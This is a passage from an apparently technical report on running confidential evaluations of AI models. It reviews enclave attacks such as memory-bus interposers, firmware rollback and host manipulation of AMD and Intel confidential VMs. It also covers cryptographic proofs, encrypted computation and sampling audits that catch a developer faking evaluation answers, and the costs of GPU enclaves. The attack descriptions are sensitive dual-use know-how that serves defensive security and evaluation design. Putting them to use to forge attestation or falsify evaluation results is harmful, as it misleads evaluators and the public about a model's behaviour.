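Nvidia promises more than the CPU makers do. Its white paper, published two months before TEE.fail, lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and says that interposers on the PCIe and DDR memory buses should not be able to leak data or code. It excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks". But it leaves protecting the CPU's memory to Intel and AMD, which exclude interposer attacks altogether. A customer who read only Nvidia's paper would expect protection that the complete system doesn't have.

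Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." He is right about an evaluation on somebody else's premises, where the enclave must protect the weights from the machine's owner. The chipmakers' position is easier to defend for ordinary cloud customers, who mainly need protection from other customers, hackers and employees working remotely, none of whom can attach an interposer.

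Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover the data even if it physically inspected the memory. This is true if the provider copies the memory once, but not if it watches the memory bus for long enough. They also assume that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chipmaker to break the enclave's guarantees. With the TEE.fail attack, a provider willing to open its own servers can break them without the chipmaker's help.

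### Attacks that need no physical access

Several attacks published in 2026 require only control of the host's software, so an administrator can carry them out without physical access to the server. Most of them target AMD's SEV-SNP.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) manipulates the internal network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. A malicious host misdirects messages during startup, so the security processor sets up the protection incorrectly. The host can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeds every time. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) uses a related method to make the security processor write the attacker's values into memory.

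StackWarp, another attack on AMD processors, interferes with the *stack*, where a running program keeps temporary data. CISPA, the German research centre whose scientists discovered it, says it affects five generations of processors and lets an attacker manipulate programs and bypass logins. AMD has released updates. In an evaluation, a host could perhaps use such an attack to falsify a score, even without reading the weights.

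Intel's TDX has had serious flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities, the worst of which let a host take complete control of a running virtual machine when moving it to another server. Intel fixed all five before they were published in February 2026, then began a process that lets customers check whether a machine has the update. An evaluation that runs once doesn't need to move between servers, so the developer could also insist on a virtual machine that doesn't allow migration.

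Developers usually deal with software flaws by refusing machines with old firmware. AMD's design supports this by giving each firmware version a different signing key, all of them derived from a secret seed in the chip. In simplified form, the chip starts with the seed as k₂₅₅ and computes:

kᵢ₋₁ = Hash(kᵢ)

Firmware version 9 receives k₉, and version 5 receives k₅. Anyone who has k₉ can compute k₅, but nobody can run the hash backwards from k₅ to k₉. A hacker who takes over version 5 therefore can't sign a report as version 9.

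Shen and Qin defeated this protection on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They installed old firmware with a known flaw, ran their own code on the security processor and extracted the seed. With the seed, they could compute the key for every firmware version and sign a report that falsely listed the latest one. They didn't need physical access, because a host can replace the firmware through the server's remote management system.

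AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need to act, because the attack depends on an older flaw it had already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced version-specific keys to keep a host from exploiting old flaws in this way. Trask and colleagues also rely on these keys when they argue that a machine can't misreport its firmware version. A developer can avoid this attack by rejecting reports from Milan processors.

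None of these attacks breaks into an Nvidia GPU, but attestation doesn't yet cover every part of a multi-GPU system. In a Blackwell server, the host can divide the GPUs among several customers and manage the switches that connect them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that a customer can check the CPU, the GPUs and some signs of the connection's health, but can't yet check the program that manages the switches or the routes it has set. Blackwell encrypts the traffic between GPUs, so a wrong route should not expose the weights by itself, but the customer still has to trust the host more than with a single-GPU system.

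### Who can open the server

The two sides can choose a host whose staff would gain little from an attack. The table compares three possibilities.

| Host | Who can open the machine | Secret at risk | Who would have to collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's premises | Evaluator's staff | Weights | Nobody; the evaluator could act alone |
| Developer's own cloud | Developer's staff | Questions | Nobody; the developer could act alone |
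| Neutral cloud | Cloud company's staff | Both | The cloud company and the evaluator, to get the evaluator the weights; the cloud company and the developer, to get the developer the questions |

Hosting on the evaluator's premises is the riskiest arrangement for the developer. An honest evaluator still wouldn't hold a readable copy of the model. But a frontier model is valuable enough to attract skilled thieves, and a small organisation can't guard a server as well as a large data centre. A bribed employee or a burglar might need only a few minutes with the server.

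Hosting the enclave in the developer's own cloud is much safer for the weights, which stay where they already were. But it puts the evaluator's questions at risk of being read by the developer, the party the evaluator most wants to keep them from. Leaked weights would be the greater loss, because the developer can't take them back from competitors, while the evaluator can replace leaked questions with some effort. If one side has to accept the risk, there is a reasonable case that it should be the evaluator, but the enclave then adds little protection beyond the developer's promise not to look at the questions.

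If a neutral cloud company hosts the enclave, neither the developer nor the evaluator can open the machine. The cloud company could still steal from both of them, and the largest cloud companies also build AI models. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company has already entrusted its weights to that company, so running the evaluation there adds little risk to the weights and gives the evaluator a host other than the developer. That host may not be fully neutral, because the developer is probably a much bigger customer than the evaluator.

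Large cloud companies have strong reasons not to attack their customers. A former Google engineer quoted in the forum post says that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business." According to the post, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance, and installing an interposer there would involve too many people to stay secret for long.

A government could apply pressure more quietly. US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, according to the post. These letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The post argues that a government could defeat the enclave by obtaining data from the cloud company and secret keys from the chipmaker, although it calls the part about the chipmaker's keys speculative. This risk matters most for a public institute that tests models on another country's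 cloud with questions it would not want that country's government to read.

### What this means for the Gemini pilot

In the 2026 pilot, the weights faced no new physical risk because they never left Google. But the prompts from AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute were in a building run by Google, which was not supposed to read them and could have attacked the hardware without anyone's help.

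Google also had easier ways to get the prompts. It had supplied inference code that AVERI couldn't inspect, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. The forum post describes another possible route. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain small programs that the operating system runs with full access to memory. According to the post, Google Cloud delivers these tables through an unmeasured channel, and Google publishes no signed values to compare them with. If this also applies to Confidential Space, the service the pilot used, Google could have added code to the virtual machine without changing the measurements AVERI relied on.

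There is no sign that Google did any of this. TEE.fail hardly changes the assessment of the pilot, because AVERI already had to trust Google before the attack became public and would have had to even if Intel's memory encryption were perfect. The enclave did make it harder for an individual Google employee to read the prompts.

Moving the evaluation to another company's cloud would have given AVERI stronger protection, especially if Google had also published or replaced its proprietary code. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's Azure, where neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the hardware. But Google would have had to send the Gemini weights to a competitor's data centre, and the most recent attacks show that the operator could extract them. Few developers would accept that risk for a small gain in the evaluator's confidence.

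### Proving where the machine is

A forged report looks the same wherever the forger is, so the developer needs separate evidence that the machine is in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only processors known to be in secure locations. A report signed with a key from a server elsewhere would then fail because it would carry the wrong chip's identity.

Such a list is hard to maintain for a public network that anyone can join, but easy for an evaluation that uses one machine. The developer could send someone to inspect the server and record its identity. A thief might already have taken the key, so the parties should also give the machine a new identity once it is secure. According to the forum post, a factory reset does this on Intel's processors.

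Cloud companies can vouch for their machines instead. Microsoft and Amazon sign a statement that a virtual machine is in their cloud, and Google does so for Confidential Space but not for its ordinary confidential virtual machines. Intel has designed a standard way, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, for any operator to sign for the processors it controls. The specification existed when the post appeared, but the tools had not shipped.

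A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that a particular machine is in a provider's possession. The project also plans to use Rezabek and colleagues' method, which ties the processor's report to a second security component in the same machine, but has not yet deployed it. Human checks are slow, but an evaluation needs very few of them.

Proof of location works well against an outsider who pretends to run a data centre, but it would not have helped AVERI because it does nothing against the company that really runs the data centre.

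### Locks, separate verifiers and revoked keys

An evaluator that wants to host a developer's model could keep the server in a room that neither side can enter alone. The developer could inspect the machine, seal it and watch it by camera until the evaluation ends. This suits a test that lasts a day or two. The developer must watch throughout the run, because if it only discovered a broken seal the next morning, the weights might already have been stolen.

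Using a verifier separate from the cloud provider removes one opportunity to cheat. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs together. With such a service, AVERI would not have had to rely on Google's verdict about its own machine. But any verifier will accept a report signed with a stolen key until someone reports the theft, and a separate verifier can't reveal what Google's hidden code does.

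Once a chipmaker learns that a key has leaked, it can revoke the key, and verifiers will reject later reports that use it. Revocation can't recover weights that the developer has already sent. It also depends on someone noticing the theft, which is unlikely when the thief only watched the memory bus. A new key for the same machine would be vulnerable to the same attack, because the memory encryption would not have changed. Revocation and updates are much more useful against software flaws, because the repaired machine is safer.

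### Running the test on two kinds of hardware

The two sides could run the evaluation twice, once on Intel hardware in one cloud and once on AMD hardware in another. To fake a result without the scores disagreeing, a dishonest host would have to falsify both runs, so a flaw in one company's chips would not be enough. According to the forum post, adding operators generally strengthens a guarantee of correct results but weakens a guarantee of secrecy, since every operator that holds a secret could leak it.

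A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose each host has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the other:

- chance that both falsify the score: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%
- chance that at least one steals the secrets: 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9.8%

The second host makes a false score 20 times less likely but nearly doubles the chance of theft. The 5% figure is only an illustration, and two hosts that use the same GPUs or software are not fully independent. The evaluator could limit its own risk by sending the second host a random sample of the questions. The developer can't limit its risk this way, because the model needs all its weights to answer even one question. Using two hosts therefore makes the most sense when the model's weights are already public, or when a false score would do more harm than a leak.

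### If the signatures themselves fail

All these checks depend on digital signatures, from the certificate chain that *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes for AMD's processors to a cloud company's statement about a machine's location. Someone who could forge the signatures mathematically could pass the checks without an interposer, a stolen key or access to any server.

Shen and Qin note that AMD's reports use ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could break this common signature method. Post-quantum methods are designed to resist such an attack.

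A forged signature helps a thief only if the developer accepts it before sending the weights. The encryption on the weights has to stay secure for much longer, because a host can record the encrypted transfer and wait for a way to break it. The developer and the evaluator could already use post-quantum encryption for the transfer, since ordinary software inside the enclave handles that step. They have to wait for the manufacturer to replace the chip's signature method.

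## Proofs and encrypted computation without trusted hardware

Cryptography can replace a trusted chip, so that neither side has to rely on Intel, Nvidia or the owner of the server. A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular model earned a score without revealing the weights, but it doesn't hide the questions from the developer. *Encrypted computation* can run a model on questions that the developer can't read, though it doesn't by itself show which model ran.

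### How a proof ties an answer to secret weights

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave the first full demonstration of such proofs for evaluating many types of model. In their scheme, a company keeps its model's weights secret and publishes the model's accuracy on a public test, with a proof that anyone can check.

The company first publishes a *commitment*, a short string such as a hash that fixes the weights. Software then turns the model into a *circuit*, a long list of equations. For a tiny model with two secret weights, w₁ and w₂, and inputs a and b, the equations could be:

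```
u = w₁ × a
v = w₂ × b
s = u + v
```

An honest run satisfies every equation. Proof systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as a clock wraps around at 12, so the software has to convert the model's fractions to whole numbers. Wrapping can let a developer cheat. If the prime were 101, 60 + 50 would count as 9, and a developer could use 9 in place of the true sum, 110. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by bounding the numbers in every equation so that they can't wrap.

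For each question, the company runs the model and proves that all the equations hold. Checking them one by one would take as long as running the model and would reveal the weights. The proof instead combines them with a random number, r. Let e₁ be the difference between the two sides of the first equation, e₂ the difference for the second, and so on. In a simple version, the company has to show that this sum is zero:

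e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹ = 0

If every equation holds, the sum is zero for any r. If any of the n equations fails, at most n − 1 values of r make the sum zero. With a million equations and 2¹²⁴ possible values of r, roughly the range Sable uses, the chance that a false run would pass this check is below 10⁻³¹. The software computes r from a hash of the committed values, so the company can't choose those values to suit r. Further steps show that the sum comes from the committed values, and random masking keeps them secret.

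Finally, the company combines the proofs for all the questions. It can bundle them, which lets readers count the correct answers but also lets a competitor train a copy of the model on the answers. Or it can use another circuit to check every proof, compare the answers with the key and reveal only the accuracy. South and colleagues point out that the second method takes more computing and requires someone to audit the scoring code.

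Their scheme still reveals the general type of model, such as whether it is a transformer, the design behind most language models. The language models they tested were also tiny. The best known was nanoGPT, a replica of GPT-2, which they ran on a sample of programming problems.

### Proofs for much larger models

Proving a larger model's outputs was very slow until recently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token for LLaMA-2-7B. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which can prove outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the proving work grows with this smaller number.

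*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

| System | Largest model proved | Reported speed | Hides the weights? |
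|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 111 tokens a second | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 a second | No |

These speeds aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things. DeepProve covers every token of a reply (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, *DeepProve*, 2026). FlashProve's speed counts all the tokens that pass through the model, including the question, but by default each proof checks only one token of output. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks a whole reply by a looser standard. FlashProve reaches its top speed only when it proves 24 requests together. For a single request, it proves about 17 tokens a second, according to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), and no request can exceed 1,024 tokens.

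Sable covers whole replies, including the random choice of words and the point at which the model stops. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model completely. Two tests of 10,000 questions each, with one proof per question, would produce that many, so Sable suits open models.

FlashProve and Sable both prove an integer version of the model, which doesn't always behave like the original. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. Benchmark scores can differ much less. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU. A proven score still applies only to the integer version, so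 a developer that sells the original has to show separately that the two perform alike.

A proof doesn't depend on a secret key inside a chip, so the attacks on memory encryption don't let anyone forge one. The evaluator has to trust the software instead. FlashProve's designers proved its protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. But Pogorelec reports that the designers don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them.

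### Why the developer still sees the questions

The developer has to run the program that makes the proof because it needs the weights, and the program also needs the questions in readable form. South and colleagues assume that the test is public. The evaluator in the running example, who has 10,000 secret questions, would be no better off than with an API.

The evaluator can at least wait to send the questions until the developer has published its commitment. The developer then can't train the tested model on them, and the proofs show that it didn't pass them to another model. But the developer can keep the questions and train its next model on them, so an evaluator that wants to reuse them needs a way to keep them encrypted while the model runs.

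### A dot product on secret-shared numbers

In *secure multi-party computation*, two or more parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. They split every number into random-looking pieces called *shares* and calculate with the shares. This method can solve the millionaires' problem without an enclave.

Most of a language model's work consists of computing *dot products*, which means multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. If the developer's weights are 3 and 5 and the evaluator's inputs are 2 and 4, the dot product is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. To keep the numbers small, this example replaces every result with its remainder after division by 100, so 106 becomes 6 and −37 becomes 63.

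The developer splits 3 into 71 and 32, which add up to 103, or 3 if only the last two digits are kept, and sends 32 to the evaluator. On its own, 32 could be a share of any number from 0 to 99. The evaluator splits its input, 2, in the same way. To add the two inputs, each side just adds the shares it holds. To multiply them, the two sides also need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. A preparation step supplies these shares without revealing a or b to either side.

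| | Developer's share | Evaluator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, w = 3 | 71 | 32 |
| Input, x = 2 | 45 | 57 |
| Random number, a = 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Random number, b = 61 | 30 | 31 |
| Product, c = a × b = 40 | 77 | 63 |

The multiplication takes three steps:

1. Each side subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. They exchange the results and add them up to get d = w − a = 63 and e = x − b = 41. Because a and b are random, d and e reveal nothing about w and x.
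2. Each side calculates c + d × b + e × a with its own shares of a, b and c. The developer also adds d × e.
3. The developer now holds 65 and the evaluator 41. Together they make 106, which counts as 6, the product of 3 and 2.

The method works because w × x = (a + d)(b + e) = c + d × b + e × a + d × e. Suppose the same steps for 5 × 4 leave the developer with 91 and the evaluator with 29. Each side adds its two results, which gives the developer 56 and the evaluator 70. These add up to 126, which counts as 26, the correct dot product. In an evaluation, the two sides would run the whole model and the grading this way, and combine their shares only for the final score.

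Every multiplication of two secret numbers requires an exchange of messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications per token. Real systems group these exchanges by layer, but the two sides still send each other a very large amount of data.

### Homomorphic encryption

*Fully homomorphic encryption* needs much less communication because it allows calculations directly on encrypted numbers. The evaluator would encrypt 2 and 4 and send them to the developer, who would multiply the encrypted numbers by 3 and 5 and add the results. The developer would return an encrypted 26 that only the evaluator could decrypt. This suits an evaluation because the developer keeps the weights and cannot read the questions. But the developer has to be willing to let the evaluator see the model's answers.

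Each calculation adds a little random noise to the encrypted numbers, and too much noise makes them impossible to decrypt. The developer therefore has to refresh them regularly by a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*. Bootstrapping took 62.3% of the running time in an earlier system, according to *ENSI* (2025), whose design reduces this to 1% on a model of 700 million weights.

Researchers have since moved on to somewhat larger models. *Cachemir* (2026) generates text with Llama-3-8B on a single GPU, and *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) runs an encrypted input of 128 tokens through all 32 layers of the same model. The model in the running example has 93 times as many weights as Llama-3-8B.

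### Why non-linear layers cost so much

Language models also use steps that aren't additions or multiplications. One common step replaces negative numbers with zero. Another, *softmax*, uses exponentials and division to turn numbers into proportions.

In the shared dot product, the developer holds 56 and the evaluator holds 70, which in this arithmetic add up to the hidden number, 26. If the evaluator held 30 instead, the total would be 86, which stands for −14. Neither side can tell from its own share whether the number is negative, so they need a longer protocol to compare it with zero without revealing it. Homomorphic encryption has a similar difficulty, because the developer can't see the sign of an encrypted number. Many systems replace such steps with approximations made of additions and multiplications. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision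 Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* that current methods struggle to be both efficient and precise.

Non-linear steps slow down proofs too. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a developer trained a model, softmax alone took 56–64% of the proving time for four models with between one and two billion weights.

### TRUCE and the 10,000 questions

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) compared these methods in a platform for private benchmarks. They ran Llama-2-7B on an ordinary H100 GPU, on an H100 in confidential mode, and on two H100 machines using multi-party computation. They used the Lambada benchmark, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, with 100 tokens per sample. The table multiplies their times by 10,000 and adds FlashProve, with a full 1,024 tokens for each question and answer.

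| Method | Model | Time per question | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | Llama-2-7B | 0.053 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Enclave | Llama-2-7B | 0.054 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Multi-party computation | Llama-2-7B | 12.27 seconds | 34 hours |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick | 9.2 seconds | 26 hours |

If the model in the running example uses 40 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token, as GLM-5.2 does, proving its answers would take about 2.4 times as much work as for Maverick, or two and a half days on one GPU. The proofs would take up 188 gigabytes. This modest extrapolation from the Maverick figure assumes that proving time grows in proportion to the weights used per token and that the evaluator needs only one token per answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. Answers of 2,000 tokens would not fit.

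The estimate for multi-party computation is much less certain, because the model is 106 times as large as Llama-2-7B. The two sides would also have to hide which 40 billion weights each token uses, since this depends on the question. If they did so by using all 744 billion for every token, the test would take about five months.

At this speed, multi-party computation would be impractical for longer answers, because the model has to run again for every new token. PUMA, another multi-party system, needed about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-weight model, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). At that rate, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 19 years, even with this small model.

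Network traffic is another obstacle. Rajore and colleagues report 199,000 gigabytes of traffic for 5,153 samples, or about 39 gigabytes each. Their two machines had a 24-gigabit connection, and an evaluator and developer in different cities would probably have a slower one.

The fastest multi-party systems also assume that both sides follow the protocol and that everyone knows the model's architecture. An enclave can hide the architecture and doesn't rely on the developer to follow the protocol. Stricter protocols can catch a party that deviates, but the developer could still enter the weights of a different model at the start. To rule this out, the developer would have to commit to the weights and prove that it used them, which would require more computation.

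### Checking a random sample

The evaluator can save most of the proving time by checking only some of the answers. The developer first runs the whole test and publishes a commitment to its weights and all 10,000 answers. After that, the evaluator chooses 300 answers at random, and the developer proves that the committed model produced them. With FlashProve on Maverick, the proofs would take about 46 minutes instead of 26 hours.

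Suppose the developer falsified 1% of the answers, or 100. The chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them follows from a standard formula, which *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies to altered model files. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n:

1 − C(9,900, 300) / C(10,000, 300) ≈ 95.3%

The simpler calculation 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ gives 95.1%. These 100 false answers could raise the score by at most one percentage point, so the developer would run a high risk for a small gain. If the developer falsified only ten answers, the sample would include at least one of them 26% of the time, but the score could rise by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

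Sampling is much less reliable when a single answer matters. If one of the 10,000 answers contained working instructions for a weapon and the developer replaced it with a refusal, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including the replaced answer. The evaluator should ask for proofs of every answer in such a test, or at least of every refusal.

Some methods also sample within each answer, proving only a few pieces of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes this for models of up to 70 billion weights. If an audit samples three of 161 pieces and only one piece is false, it has a 1.9% chance of finding it. Reaching 95% would take about 160 independent audits of the same fault. A developer that substituted a cheaper model would be much easier to catch, because most of the pieces would be wrong.

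Song samples both the computation and the output tokens, and allows for the rounding differences of ordinary GPUs, so the developer can generate proofs for the model it actually serves. Under the default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073.

The checks that require the least computation can reveal weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check in which the developer discloses the weights along one path of neurons through the model, and the checker verifies that path in about 12 milliseconds. A developer who wants to keep the model closed could therefore allow only a limited number of these checks.

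An inspector could also recompute the 300 answers on the developer's premises, which needs no proof system and takes little more time than running the model. The developer would see those 300 questions, but the other 9,700 would stay secret if it had run the test under homomorphic encryption.

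## What a confidential evaluation costs in computing, time and staff

Running a model in an enclave adds little to the computing bill if the software is suitable. In the running example, a test of 10,000 questions on rented GPUs would cost about $200, including roughly $12 for the enclave's overhead. Staff cost far more, because lawyers must agree on terms, reviewers must read code, and engineers must make two organisations' software work together on a machine that neither can look inside.

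### Where an enclave slows the GPU

A GPU in confidential mode calculates at almost full speed. Most delays come from its link to the CPU, which sends it a constant stream of short commands. Confidential mode encrypts these commands, and Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, found that this increased the time to send one command on Nvidia's B200 from 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds.

The extra 12 microseconds add up because a model can need hundreds of commands to write one token. In each step, the model writes one token for every request in the batch, and a simple formula predicts the delay:

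extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In a test with a nine-billion-parameter model handling eight requests at a time, the software sent about 185 commands per step. The formula predicts that this adds 2.2 milliseconds to each step, which normally took 4.51 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds.

A larger batch spreads this delay over more tokens. Software can also reduce the delay by sending fewer commands. Nvidia's *CUDA Graphs* feature records the commands for a step and replays the recording with a single command. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without a recording, but only 4% longer with one.

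Reading results back can cause an even larger delay. Ordinarily, the CPU copies new tokens from the GPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, the GPU has to wait for the copy. With the standard version of SGLang, a program for running language models, this wait made an eight-billion-weight model 34–39% slower. Asad and Grunseid then used a modified version that copies in the background, and the slowdown almost disappeared in most of their tests of a 72-billion-weight model.

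### The 5% figure and later measurements

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5% in their accounts of both the Gemini pilot and the 2024 trial, but they didn't measure it in either project. The figure in the Gemini paper comes from a 2023 article about the H100 on Nvidia's technical blog. It may be accurate for calculations inside the GPU, but whoever rents the machine also pays for the time the GPU spends waiting.

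Later studies, including *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), measured whole systems. Some studies report lost speed and others extra time, and the two percentages can differ widely for the same slowdown. For example, a model that runs 39% slower needs 64% more time for the same work. The table converts the results to extra machine time, which determines the rent.

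| Study | GPUs | Model and conditions | Extra machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 21% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 request at a time | 63% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, 64 at a time | 35% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software, 64 at a time | 64% |
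| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | Usually about 1%, at most 7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), long answers | 1.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Same model, long answers | 3–4% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Same model, short answers | 17% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 at a time | 1–8% |

Schambach and colleagues don't clearly define their percentages. They probably mean extra time, because at the largest batch size the delay between tokens rose by almost the same percentage.

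Wang and colleagues at Mozilla used the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot, and they recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity for similar systems. The pilot's overhead was therefore probably above 5%, although Google's software may behave differently from the programs in these tests.

The 30-billion-weight model slowed down more than the smaller Mistral, probably in large part because it uses fewer weights for each token (about three billion), so the GPU has less calculating to do between commands. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that larger models may need more spare capacity, but in the other results, too, the delays matter less when the GPU has more work to do at each step. In Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), for example, confidential mode added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-weight model given inputs of about 8,000 tokens.

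Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own 14 measurements average about 96%, with a low of 92.5%. An evaluator with up-to-date software and large batches can expect similar performance, but should run a short trial first because the standard version of the same software can be far slower.

Loading models is also much slower in confidential mode. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), one H100 that had to keep swapping between models produced 45–70% more output with confidential mode off, mainly because it didn't have to encrypt and decrypt each model as it loaded. An evaluator comparing several models can therefore save time by finishing the tests on each one before loading the next.

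### The test on GLM-5.1

The overhead also depends on what the evaluator wants to see. Pour Demain ran its test on eight H200s with GLM-5.1, which is the same size as the model in the running example. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, report that confidential mode added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% with vLLM-Lens attached.

vLLM-Lens inserts *hooks*, short pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. Replaying a CUDA Graphs recording doesn't run any Python, so the tool has to switch CUDA Graphs off. The CPU then sends every command separately, and each one incurs the encryption delay. A comparison, apparently on a different model, separates the effect of the hooks from the effect of switching off CUDA Graphs:

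| Set-up | Unprotected | Confidential | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on, no hooks | 0.445 seconds | 0.494 seconds | 11.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, no hooks | 1.589 seconds | 2.114 seconds | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, with hooks | 1.567 seconds | 2.168 seconds | 38.3% |

Switching off CUDA Graphs tripled the overhead of confidential mode, and the hooks added only about five percentage points to it. Without CUDA Graphs, the model took 3.6 times as long even without confidential mode. With hooks and confidential mode as well, it took 4.9 times as long as an ordinary run, though most of that increase would also occur on an unprotected machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest leaving CUDA Graphs on for every layer without a hook, but nobody has yet adapted the tool to do this.

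The H200 doesn't encrypt traffic between GPUs, so the 6.7% leaves out a cost that newer GPUs would add.

### A budget for the 10,000 questions

At one byte per weight, the model in the running example takes up 744 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, which leaves 384 gigabytes for the computation. Much of this goes to the *cache*, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. A larger cache allows larger batches. On eight B200s, the cloud company Vultr had room in the cache for about 691,000 tokens after loading GLM-5, another model of this size. At 150 tokens per question and 2,000 per answer, that is enough for about 320 questions at once.

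Downloading the weights over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about ten minutes:

744 gigabytes ÷ 1.25 gigabytes per second ≈ 595 seconds

The CPU then has to pass the weights to the GPUs in encrypted form. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second. Even at the lower speed, eight GPUs loading 93 gigabytes each at the same time would need only 27 seconds. Encryption hardly matters when the model loads only once, although it greatly slowed the work of Martínez Ibarra and colleagues. Attestation took about 1.2 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' work.

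Running the test takes much longer. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200* reports 572 tokens a second per GPU, counting eight input tokens for every output token. The model processes input much faster than it writes, so this speed would be too optimistic for short questions with long answers. A cautious estimate counts only the output, which is one ninth of the total, or about 64 tokens a second per GPU. At that speed, eight GPUs would write the 20 million tokens in about 11 hours.

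SemiAnalysis lists prices from $1.22 to $2.05 per GPU-hour. At the highest price, the server costs $16.40 an hour, and the budget is:

| Item | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading the weights | 10 minutes | $2.70 |
| Loading them onto the GPUs | 27 seconds | $0.12 |
| Attestation | 1.2 seconds | Less than a cent |
| Running the test without protection | 10.9 hours | $179 |
| Enclave overhead at 6.7% | 44 minutes | $12 |
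| Total | 11.8 hours | $194 |

An overhead of 25%, the top of the range that Wang and colleagues recommend planning for, would add $45 instead of $12. In either case, the total is about $1 per 100,000 tokens generated. The Attestable Audits prototype had no GPU, so it cost almost six times as much per token, even though its model was about a hundredth of the size.

Compressing the weights further would save more than leaving out the enclave. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5* reports that a 4-bit version on newer GPUs delivers up to 3.65 times the performance per dollar of an 8-bit version on older ones. Most of this gain comes from the compression, and only a factor of 1.22 comes from the GPUs. But evaluating a 4-bit version makes sense only if customers use it too.

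### Repeated runs, internal measurements and agents

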